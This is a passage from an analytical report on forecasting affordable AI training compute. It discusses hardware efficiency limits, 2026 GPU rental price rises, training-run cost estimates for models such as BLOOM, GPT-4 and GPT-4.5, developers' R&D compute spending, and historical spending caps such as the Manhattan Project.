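This limit is about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. GPU efficiency has doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in about 2044.

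Energy costs also limit how far the price can fall. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, enough for 1.7 × 10²³ operations at the maximum efficiency. Cotra's ceiling is six times higher, so a developer paying that rate for electricity couldn't reach it even if the chips were free. Ho and colleagues aimed only to be right within an order of magnitude, so their estimate doesn't rule out her ceiling. But it already assumes 4-bit arithmetic, and using numbers with more bits would lower the limit. Ho and colleagues think that training runs beyond 10³⁵ physical FLOP would probably need a radical change, such as adiabatic computing, which recovers energy that ordinary chips release as heat. With Cotra's inputs, affordable compute passes 10³⁵ before the end of the century.

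Two years of electricity for an H100 currently costs about a thirtieth as much as its share of the cluster's cost. Cheaper hardware alone could therefore lower the price of compute roughly thirtyfold before electricity costs prevented further declines.

Gains from shorter number formats will run out sooner, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that manufacturers can keep getting them. Cotra expected a sixfold gain from chip design. Moving from 16 bits to 4 could supply a factor of four of that, and manufacturers have already built chips for it. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured 41% annual growth, which would give a gain of about 960 times over 20 years. Excluding the one-off jump to 16-bit hardware and tensor cores, the growth rate falls to 24%, which would give a gain of only 74 times over the same period.

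Factories are another constraint. The cost of a leading chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. A factory that opened in Taiwan in 2020 cost $17 billion, or 0.02% of world GDP. If costs keep doubling every four years while the world economy grows by 3% a year, a single factory will cost 1% of world GDP in about 2047. If factory costs instead grow by 13% a year, a lower estimate of the trend, a factory will reach that share in 2062.

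So far, rising output has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, because each new factory makes more chips. If demand were too low to justify a full-size factory, a smaller one would be cheaper to build but much less efficient, since some of the machines don't work at all below a certain size. The industry would probably respond by building new generations less often, which would slow the improvement in chips.

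None of these limits has to stop progress before about 2030. Until then, it is reasonable to assume growth of 40% a year. For the late 2030s and 2040s, a rate closer to 25% is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on another one-off gain as large as the one from tensor cores.

### Rents went up in 2026

A chip's hourly rent normally falls as it ages and faster chips replace it, but in 2026 rents rose, even for old models. Most reports rely on data from Ornn, a company that arranges GPU rentals and publishes a price index, but they give different figures for the increase. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) both cite an October analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

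| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, Russian article |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | some increase | 9% |

A mix-up between two measures probably explains the disagreement. According to Asianet Newsable, Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with what they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. The gaps ranged from 9% to 143%. The smallest and largest figures in the Russian article are the same, so it seems to have reported these gaps as increases since January. If so, 35% is the better figure for the H100 and 160% for the H200.

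The measured change in rent also depends on the starting date. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% below their January levels in the first quarter and began recovering in April. If the H100's rent ended 35% above its January level, it had risen about 75% from its low.

The level of rents is also uncertain. Ornn's price for an H100 was $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The separate index of completed rentals reported by EconoTimes was only $2.74 in mid-October, even after rising over the previous month. By 28 November, a third series had the newer B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That series uses implied prices, so comparing it with Ornn's September price of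 $6.75 for a B200 would not give a reliable growth rate.

Sellers also report price increases. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports both claims. IREN, which builds data centres and rents out chips, told investors that a leading AI laboratory had contracted for H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Nvidia and IREN both benefit if investors believe that old chips hold their value, but the indexes also show increases.

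If compute per dollar normally doubles every two years, a 35% rise in rental prices cancels about ten months of progress. The 160% rise in the H200's rental price cancels nearly three years.

### Shortages and profit margins

A chip's rent depends on supply and demand as well as on how good the chip is. Kress described demand as "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Chip makers can't increase supply quickly, because an AI chip needs several scarce inputs and a shortage of any one delays the finished product.

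Memory is the clearest example. AI processors use stacks of very fast memory placed beside them, and only a few companies make that memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, and it cost 39% more to rent at Ornn's September prices. Its rent also rose much faster during the year. Many renters evidently want memory, which matters especially for serving large models to users, and they bid against developers who need chips for training.

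Packaging can also be a bottleneck. A finished processor can't be used until the manufacturer has joined it and the memory stacks on a shared base, which requires specialised equipment.

Finished chips then need a building with power. IREN cites an average of 18 months to build a 50-megawatt data centre, before chip installation. S&P Global Energy estimates that GPU shipments will require more than 60 gigawatts of additional data centre capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. Delays in getting power to new chips make chips already running more valuable.

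Profit margins determine how much of a technical gain reaches the buyer. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so its customers paid about four times the production cost on average. If competition cut the margin to 50%, prices could halve without any technical progress, but this would be a one-off gain, like the three factors of two on Cotra's list. Nvidia expected its margin to fall only to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, as it shipped more of its new Rubin chips.

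Prices for AI services fell while rents rose. Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Providers can charge less per token by running smaller models or getting more tokens from each chip, so falling token prices are not evidence that a FLOP has become cheaper.

### Who pays the higher price

A developer who rents by the hour pays the new price immediately. A long contract protects the developer until renewal and usually starts at a lower price. IREN reports charging $22 million a year per megawatt on a five-year contract and more than $40 million on a shorter one. If each chip and its share of the server use two kilowatts, those prices come to about $5 and $9 per chip-hour. The five-year customer also paid about 90% of the cost of the chips in advance, so part of the discount compensates it for paying early.

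The discount is sometimes smaller. In China in October, a five-year quote for H100 servers was about 3% below a recent one-year quote, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*.

When chip rents rise, a training run costs more even for a company that owns its chips and pays no rent. Google, for example, designs its own chips and so avoids most of Nvidia's margin, but it also rents them to customers and has started selling them. If it uses 10,000 of them for its own training run, it gives up the money customers would have paid. Its accounts leave out this lost income, so they will show a low cost for the run. Google may still go ahead, because it doesn't have to find the extra cash.

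The largest developers are therefore less exposed than the rental indexes suggest, but they are still affected. The customer that accepted double the price for IREN's H100s was a leading laboratory. Willingness to spend concerns the one developer prepared to pay the most, so prices in long contracts are a better guide to it than hourly rents, though companies seldom publish them.

Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. In Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, two investors said they had turned down deals in companies that trade computing power, partly because the shortage might be temporary. The exchange operator CME had planned to start trading futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October but postponed the launch. If enough people buy those contracts, forecasters will be able to see what traders expect compute to cost months or years ahead.

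Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that old chips can stay valuable after a new generation arrives because companies can run freely available models on them cheaply. This would let buyers spread a chip's price over more years, as Cotra expected, though her reason was that chips would stop improving. Ornn earns money from GPU trading, so it has a financial interest in this argument.

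### Spending changes the price

The identity introduced at the start multiplies a developer's budget by FLOP per dollar, which assumes that the budget doesn't affect the price. That assumption holds for one small customer but not when every large developer increases its budget in the same year.

If all buyers double their spending on AI chips but factories can deliver only 40% more chips, the average price rises by 43%, and a developer who has doubled its budget gets 40% more compute instead of 100% more. A forecaster who projects spending from its recent growth and price from its long-run trend would overestimate affordable compute in that year. If investors lose interest, budgets shrink, but chip makers and data centre owners cut prices to fill their capacity, so affordable compute falls by less than budgets do.

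Over longer periods, spending helps make compute cheaper by paying for new factories, research and chips designed for a single use. *Transformative AI and Compute* borrows a distinction between a fast lane and a slow lane in computing. Applications in the fast lane have enough demand to get specialised processors, as Bitcoin mining did, while those in the slow lane must use general-purpose chips. AI is now in the fast lane. According to Observer, cloud companies were already running Nvidia's Rubin chips for AI in November 2026, while Nvidia expected a version for scientific simulations only in 2028.

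A forecast should link price and spending in two ways. Unexpectedly high spending should lower FLOP per dollar within a year or two, but raise it over a decade or more. The short-term link makes forecasts of affordable compute a little more certain, since errors in the two inputs partly cancel. The long-term link makes them less certain, because if AI spending stopped growing, improvements in AI chips would probably slow down too.

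The table shows the size of the long-run effect in the simplified model used to calculate the probabilities. It gives the chance that enough compute is affordable when different inputs are held at their 2025 levels.

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs as before | 8% | 51% | 80% |
| FLOP per dollar stops at 144 times its 2020 level | 8% | 39% | 46% |
| FLOP per dollar stays at its 2025 level | 6% | 26% | 32% |
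| Largest budget stays at its 2025 level | 6% | 29% | 59% |
| No algorithmic progress after 2025 | 6% | 29% | 60% |
| FLOP per dollar and the budget both stay at 2025 levels | 4% | 10% | 10% |

If spending stalls while hardware keeps improving, the model gives a 59% probability by 2100. If hardware stalls too, the probability falls to 10%. A forecaster who varies only one input at a time will miss most of that drop.

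### Is the forecast just Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption about hardware, which Astral Codex Ten paraphrased as the assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any method, even simulating evolution. Cotra had concentrated on the compute requirement, and nostalgebraist also complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

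Cotra set a ceiling, so "indefinitely" isn't strictly accurate, but her model doesn't reach that ceiling until 2078, and the gains she lists support only about a third of the rise to it. The table largely supports the objection for 2100. Holding FLOP per dollar at its 2025 level removes 48 percentage points, more than twice as many as holding either budgets or algorithms. The objection is much weaker for 2050, when budgets and algorithms matter about as much as hardware, each of the three having contributed between two and three orders of magnitude.

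Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2026 that continued hardware progress is only one of the forecast's many background assumptions, another being that no meteor hits the Earth. He argued that the model is still useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions.

He is right that a calculation can be useful even if it depends on an assumption, but the meteor is a poor comparison. A forecaster can ignore meteors because one is very unlikely to arrive this century. A hardware slowdown is quite likely, and several of the limits on transistors, energy and factories fall within the period Cotra's forecast covers.

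Alexander's other reply is stronger. He thinks AI developers are on track to build artificial general intelligence before Moore's law breaks down, so what happens to it afterwards won't matter much. This is itself a forecast, so it doesn't prove that nostalgebraist was wrong about the model. In the model, how much hardware prices matter depends on how fast algorithms improve. With Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, freezing FLOP per dollar at its 2025 level moves the median date from about 2050 to some time after 2100, if the model ever reaches 50% at all. If algorithms instead improve threefold every year from 2025 without limit, the median is 2036, and the same freeze delays it only to 2038.

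## What developers have spent on training runs

Affordable compute also depends on developers' willingness to spend, which nobody can observe directly. A developer that pays $100 million for a run might have been ready to pay five times as much. Past spending gives a lower bound on that willingness, and forecasters usually project future budgets from how fast spending has grown. Few developers publish what a run cost, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Two estimates for the same run can differ by a factor of 20 without either being wrong, because they can define "cost" differently.

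### One model, several costs

An open research collaboration trained the language model BLOOM in 2022 and published unusually full records. The final run took 1,161,261 chip-hours on 384 Nvidia A100s. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used BLOOM to check their cost estimates. Their method can also be used to calculate costs that the paper doesn't report.

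Renting the chips at cloud prices would have cost an estimated $2 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour. Buying the cluster of 384 chips would have cost about $11.8 million. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and multiplying that by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per chip.

But BLOOM's final run needed only about four months of the cluster's time, so its amortised cost includes the value the chips lost during those months. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. At that rate, an A100 had already lost about 40% of its value by early 2022. The run's amortised cost, including electricity, was between $0.8 million and $0.9 million. Writing off the full purchase price evenly over two years would raise it to about $2 million, the same as the cloud price.

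BLOOM's final training run used 37% of the project's energy, and smaller models and other preliminary work used the rest. If hardware costs split the same way, the amortised cost of the whole project was about $2.3 million.

The table sets these costs beside those of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| What the figure counts | BLOOM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the whole cluster | $11.8 million | $800 million |
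| Renting the chips for the final run | $2 million | about $80 million |
| Amortised hardware and energy for the final run | $0.8–0.9 million | $40 million |
| Amortised hardware for the final run and all experiments | about $2.3 million | $90 million |
| All of development, including research staff | no estimate | about $140–190 million |

Two of the GPT-4 figures are rough. The rental cost assumes that GPT-4 matches the study's average, with a cost based on cloud prices about twice the amortised cost. The range in the last row is based on hardware's share of total development cost, which was between 47% and 64% for the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated it.

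Recorded spending suggests that the amortised estimates are too low for developers who rent hardware. BLOOM's grant was €3 million, and 37% of that is about $1.2 million, which falls between the amortised and cloud estimates. Meta trained OPT-175B, which is about the same size as BLOOM, for 793.5 hours. Its engineers logged a cost of $2,500 an hour, which comes to $1.98 million. The cloud method gives $1.5 million for that run, and the amortised method gives $0.7 million.

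A forecaster can use any of these definitions, as long as they use the same one for FLOP per dollar. Cotra based her price on cloud rental, so the matching budget is the rental cost of a run. Multiplying the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's training hardware by the FLOP per dollar of an amortised chip would give 20 times the compute OpenAI used.

### From growth in compute to growth in cost

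The first widely cited measurements were of compute alone. In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 post for OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied 121 milestone systems dating back to 1952. They found that compute had doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning, roughly in line with Moore's law. They agreed that growth then sped up, but estimated a slower rate than Amodei and Hernandez had, with compute doubling every four to nine months, or growing 2.5 to 8 times a year.

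The 2018 rate of compute growth could hardly have lasted, because spending would have had to rise too quickly. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much each year, spending has to grow about eightfold a year. AlphaStar's training cost around $1 million in 2019, so at that rate a run in 2022 would have cost more than $500 million. GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, cost about $40 million.

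In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems released from 2009 to 2022. He found that this cost had roughly tripled each year, though it had grown more slowly for the largest systems.

The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues covers only the largest training runs. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected the 41 released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of their release. They also collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware and estimated the cost of each run in two ways.

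| Method | Models | Growth in cost a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| The same, without Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |

The researchers had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips. They used about $5,000 per chip, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale between the manufacturing cost and the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip. The estimate could be off by a factor of four, and excluding Google's models noticeably raises the growth rate.

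Cost estimates for individual runs are much less certain than the growth rate. For a model trained on Nvidia chips, the 90% range is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. An error that affects every model equally, such as a wrong networking cost, does not change the growth rate. Varying the depreciation rate and purchase dates also changed it little.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a training run, other server components 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. The study excluded buildings and training data. When experiments and staff are included, pay for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of development costs. That share changed little between GPT-3, with 25 listed contributors, and GPT-4, with 284, because hardware costs also rose, from $4 million to $90 million.

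If training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they will reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, so Cottier and colleagues projected billion-dollar runs by then. The low and high ends of the interval for the growth rate give $560 million and $2.3 billion.

Later figures from the same organisation are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, estimated that the cost of the largest models grows 2.8 times a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard gave 3.5 times in November 2026. Applied to the cost of GPT-4, these rates imply runs costing $2.1 billion and $4.7 billion at the start of 2027. The choice among three credible growth rates changes a forecast less than four years ahead by a factor of more than four.

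The costs of known runs have risen more slowly than the higher rates imply. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database at each date. As of July 2026, the record cost had risen about tenfold since GPT-4, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised it 18-fold and growth of 3.5 times a year 65-fold. Either growth in spending on single runs has slowed or the most expensive runs are missing from the database.

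### The clusters

Clusters are easier for outsiders to study than training runs because their buildings and power supplies are visible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters had grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, their power use by 2 and their computing speed by 2.5. The most powerful cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

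The cluster Google used to train Gemini Ultra had the highest power demand in the 2024 cost study, at about 35 megawatts. Speed grew 2.5 times a year and cost grew 1.9 times, so each dollar bought 32% more speed every year, close to the 30% that Rahman found for chips and their servers.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of buying the cluster behind each model grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 1.9 in the other study. Over five years, the first rate gives a 98-fold increase and the second a 25-fold increase. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because a developer may train a model on part of a cluster, and a leading cluster may never train a record-breaking model. If developers move their largest runs from parts of clusters to whole ones, the hardware behind a run grows faster than the clusters do, but only until the run fills the cluster.

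### Where the growth in compute came from

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. A run can grow because the developer spends more on hardware, because each dollar buys faster hardware, or because the run lasts longer:

growth in compute = growth in hardware spending × growth in speed per dollar × growth in run length

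Utilisation would be a fourth factor if it changed. The first two factors use the hardware's purchase price rather than its amortised cost, because amortised cost already includes the length of the run. A cluster costs the same to buy whether the run lasts 100 days or 200, but the amortised cost of the longer run is roughly twice as high.

According to Epoch's dashboard, training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year, according to figures that Cottier and colleagues cite. If the dashboard's costs are amortised, dividing cost growth by run-length growth gives the growth in hardware spending, a factor of 2.9 a year. Speed per dollar then has to grow by 43% a year to account for the total growth in training compute. That rate is within the 30% to 50% range for price-performance.

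| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on hardware | 2.9 | 67% |
| More speed per dollar | 1.43 | 22% |
| Longer runs | 1.2 | 11% |
| All three multiplied | 5.0 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its share of the logarithm of total growth. By this measure, cheaper hardware has contributed about a fifth of the growth, and a developer with a fixed hardware budget and run length could have increased training compute by only 43% a year.

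Measurements of clusters imply that training compute grows only threefold a year. This estimate multiplies the growth in cluster cost from Pilz and colleagues by their implied growth in speed per dollar and by 1.2 for run length. Some of the gap between this estimate and fivefold growth may come from the choice of models and dates. The rest could come from developers using more of each cluster for one run, from higher utilisation or from shorter number formats, all of which have a limit. If these three factors explain most of the gap, future growth will be nearer threefold than fivefold a year, unless spending on clusters speeds up. Over five years, compute would increase about 240-fold at the lower rate and 3,100-fold at the higher one.

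Run length also has a limit. The median run of known length in the 2024 study lasted 33 days, but a large run now takes months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large language model released in early 2025, for between 90 and 165 days. If run length grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, a 120-day run would become a year-long run in about six years. Developers have a good reason to keep runs well under a year, because newer chips and better algorithms arrive while a run is still going.

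### GPT-5 cost less than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each of OpenAI's numbered GPT generations used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out a few months earlier.

Developers divide training into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses what it learned, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to post-train models to reason at length before answering.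 Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods give the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

In one hypothetical example, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training would then cost another $4 million, compared with another $40 million for tripling the pretraining.

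OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI apparently had the money, since its projected spending on research and development (R&D) compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the compute used to train its flagship model fell. A forecaster who estimated OpenAI's willingness to spend from its latest flagship would have wrongly concluded that its budget had shrunk.

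In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of five times a year would have meant 56 times as much. Some runs that kept up with the trend did not produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

The largest training run is the right one to count when estimating affordable compute, even if a smaller run produced a better model. When that happens, though, growth in the largest runs is a less reliable predictor of capabilities.

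Epoch expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and further growth after that would require a much larger total budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released a GPT-6 model in September 2026, but outsiders can test the prediction only by estimating the model's training compute.

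### What reinforcement learning does to the price

Reinforcement learning makes compute more expensive because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses less of their speed than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the chips in their study. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%.

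Running 10²⁵ FLOP on chips as fast as an H100 that rent for $2 an hour costs $22 million at 25% utilisation and $112 million at 5%. If a developer moves half of its training budget from work at 25% utilisation to work at 5%, it gets 40% fewer FLOP for the same money. A forecast that assumes the utilisation of pretraining will therefore overestimate affordable compute as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget.

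It has also become less clear what counts as part of a training run. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it might mean that GPT-5's total is no longer smaller than GPT-4.5's, depending on how OpenAI made GPT-5's training data. But if earlier models are left out, a developer can make a run look cheap by doing the expensive part beforehand. When estimating what a developer can afford, it seems more sensible to count any earlier model trained mainly to make the later one, though outsiders will rarely know which models those are.

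### Most compute goes elsewhere

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final training run, with a median of 2.2. GPT-3's ratio was at least 1.14, based on its published smaller versions alone. BLOOM's was 2.7, and OPT's was roughly 2 according to its developers. More recent evidence points to much higher ratios.

Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about its investor documents. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, published theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

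| Company | R&D compute spending over one year | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI thus spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on the final runs of the models it released. This ratio is only loosely comparable to the earlier 2.2, because a company's R&D budget also covers basic research and work on later models. The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the company's share would be 12.2%, close to the other two.

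Abandoned runs fall into the other 90%. If one developer spends $300 million on a model and scraps it, and another spends the same and releases its model, only the released model enters the databases. The record of past runs therefore understates what developers have been willing to spend. When developers release a disappointing model, they may give it another name. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

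GPT-4.5 also shows that a run can use a large share of a developer's chips for months and still be a small part of its yearly spending. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for the run. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, the run used between a fifth and a half of them. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, combining the low estimates of size, duration and price gives a cost of $130 million, and combining the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Taking the middle of each range gives about $390 million, or 8% of the year's spending on R&D compute.

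In April 2024, Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. GPT-4.5 could have cost that much only if nearly every factor in the cost was at the high end of Epoch's estimates.

Serving users takes another large share of a company's chips, and that share isn't stable.

| Company and period | Total compute spending | Share for R&D |
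|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% |

Epoch AI derived the OpenAI figures from press reports, and the 2024 total depends on the assumption that OpenAI spreads research compute over two years. The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's R&D share also includes its staff's use of Claude, its AI model.

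OpenAI's R&D share fell as its products grew, while Anthropic's rose even though its revenue grew 14-fold in a year. Anthropic said that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have sold some of the compute it used for R&D. A projection that assumed a constant share for training would have been wrong for both companies within a year.

### Closed models in 2026

Developers that don't release their models' weights now publish almost nothing about training compute. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch puts its cost at around $500 million, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is about what an H100 yields when its owner spreads the cost over several years. Renting H100s for the same computation would cost $1.1 billion at the October 2026 rental index of $2.74 an hour and 35% utilisation.

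Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed account any leading developer has given of its compute, but it describes compute as a single resource shared across all of the company's work and doesn't say how much goes to training, research or customers. It does allow a check on an earlier estimate of total spending. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, a total of $6.8 billion. The actual total for compute and infrastructure was $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Totals estimated from press reports can evidently be quite accurate, but nobody has a similar check for single runs.

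A rough estimate from Anthropic's total compute spending suggests that training runs costing around a billion dollars are plausible in 2026, in line with the 2024 projection, although no published estimate for a particular model confirms one. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If two thirds went to R&D, as in the first half of the year, and a tenth of that went to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, final runs cost about $660 million in the quarter. A single run that used all the final-run spending for four months would cost almost $900 million. If final runs took MiniMax's share of R&D spending instead of OpenAI's, it would cost $2 billion.

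A developer could do a much larger training run with the chips it already has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Using them all on one run for 100 days at 35% utilisation would have provided about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the training compute of Grok 4, and cost around $8 billion at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI would also have had to stop serving roughly a billion users and cancel all its experiments during the run.

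## How far spending on training can rise

Spending on a single training run is limited by what the developer wants to spend, what it can finance or what it can physically use, whichever is smallest. Suppose a developer is willing to spend $20 billion on a run, its investors and lenders will provide $8 billion, and it can use only $5 billion worth of chips and power that year. It can carry out a $5 billion run, and more money from investors would not make the run larger until more chips arrived.

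These limits can differ widely. OpenAI probably had enough chips for an $8 billion training run at the end of 2025, but it needed them for its users and experiments. In the spending identity, desire and finance together determine willingness to spend. A physical shortage raises the price of compute or makes it unavailable at any price.

### The precedent of state projects

Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP is her estimate of the most a developer would want to spend and could finance. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she started from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which she put at about 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She expected AI to be worth more, economically and strategically, so she allowed 1% of the largest economy's GDP for up to five years. That adds up to 5% of one year's GDP, so a final run costing 1% would use a fifth of the money. This fits her assumption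 that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program took slightly smaller shares of GDP than Cotra's figure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts each at 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. It also gives their shares of federal spending, 1% for Manhattan and 2.2% for Apollo, which some later writers have mistaken for shares of GDP.

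Private investment has reached a higher share of GDP. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, gives shares for the railways and the telecoms boom. His figures are rougher, and his 0.9% for the Manhattan Project is about the project's entire cost divided by a single year's GDP.

| Investment | Peak or latest year | Share of US GDP | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
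| Federal energy research | 1980 | 0.1% | Government |
| Manhattan Project | 1946 | 0.4% | Government |
| Apollo programme | 1966 | 0.4% | Government |
| Telecoms boom | 2000 | 1.2% | Companies |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | 2026 | 2.3% | Companies |
| Railways | 1870 | 6.0% | Companies |

A state project is an odd comparison for a company that expects revenue. The US government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the moon landing, so neither had to make a profit. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with energy research, which succeeds only if private buyers want the resulting technology. A government can also tolerate overruns that would worry a lender. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million. Congressional leaders gave it almost unlimited funding in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it.

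On the other hand, funding for both state projects rose and then fell quickly, whereas Cotra's cap stays at 1% of GDP for the rest of the century. But a product that earns money can sustain spending for much longer than the race to the moon did.

The railway figure doesn't justify a cap of 6% either, because many companies built the railways, while willingness to spend concerns one developer and one run. If AI investment reached 6% of GDP, as railway investment did, and one developer accounted for a quarter of it and put a tenth of that share into its largest run, the run would cost 0.15% of GDP, well below Cotra's cap. A government could get closer to the cap by merging developers. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a state project that would spend at the Manhattan or Apollo share of GDP and pool private companies' compute. If four developers could each afford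 a $2 billion run, pooling would allow an $8 billion run without any new money.

### When growth in spending runs out

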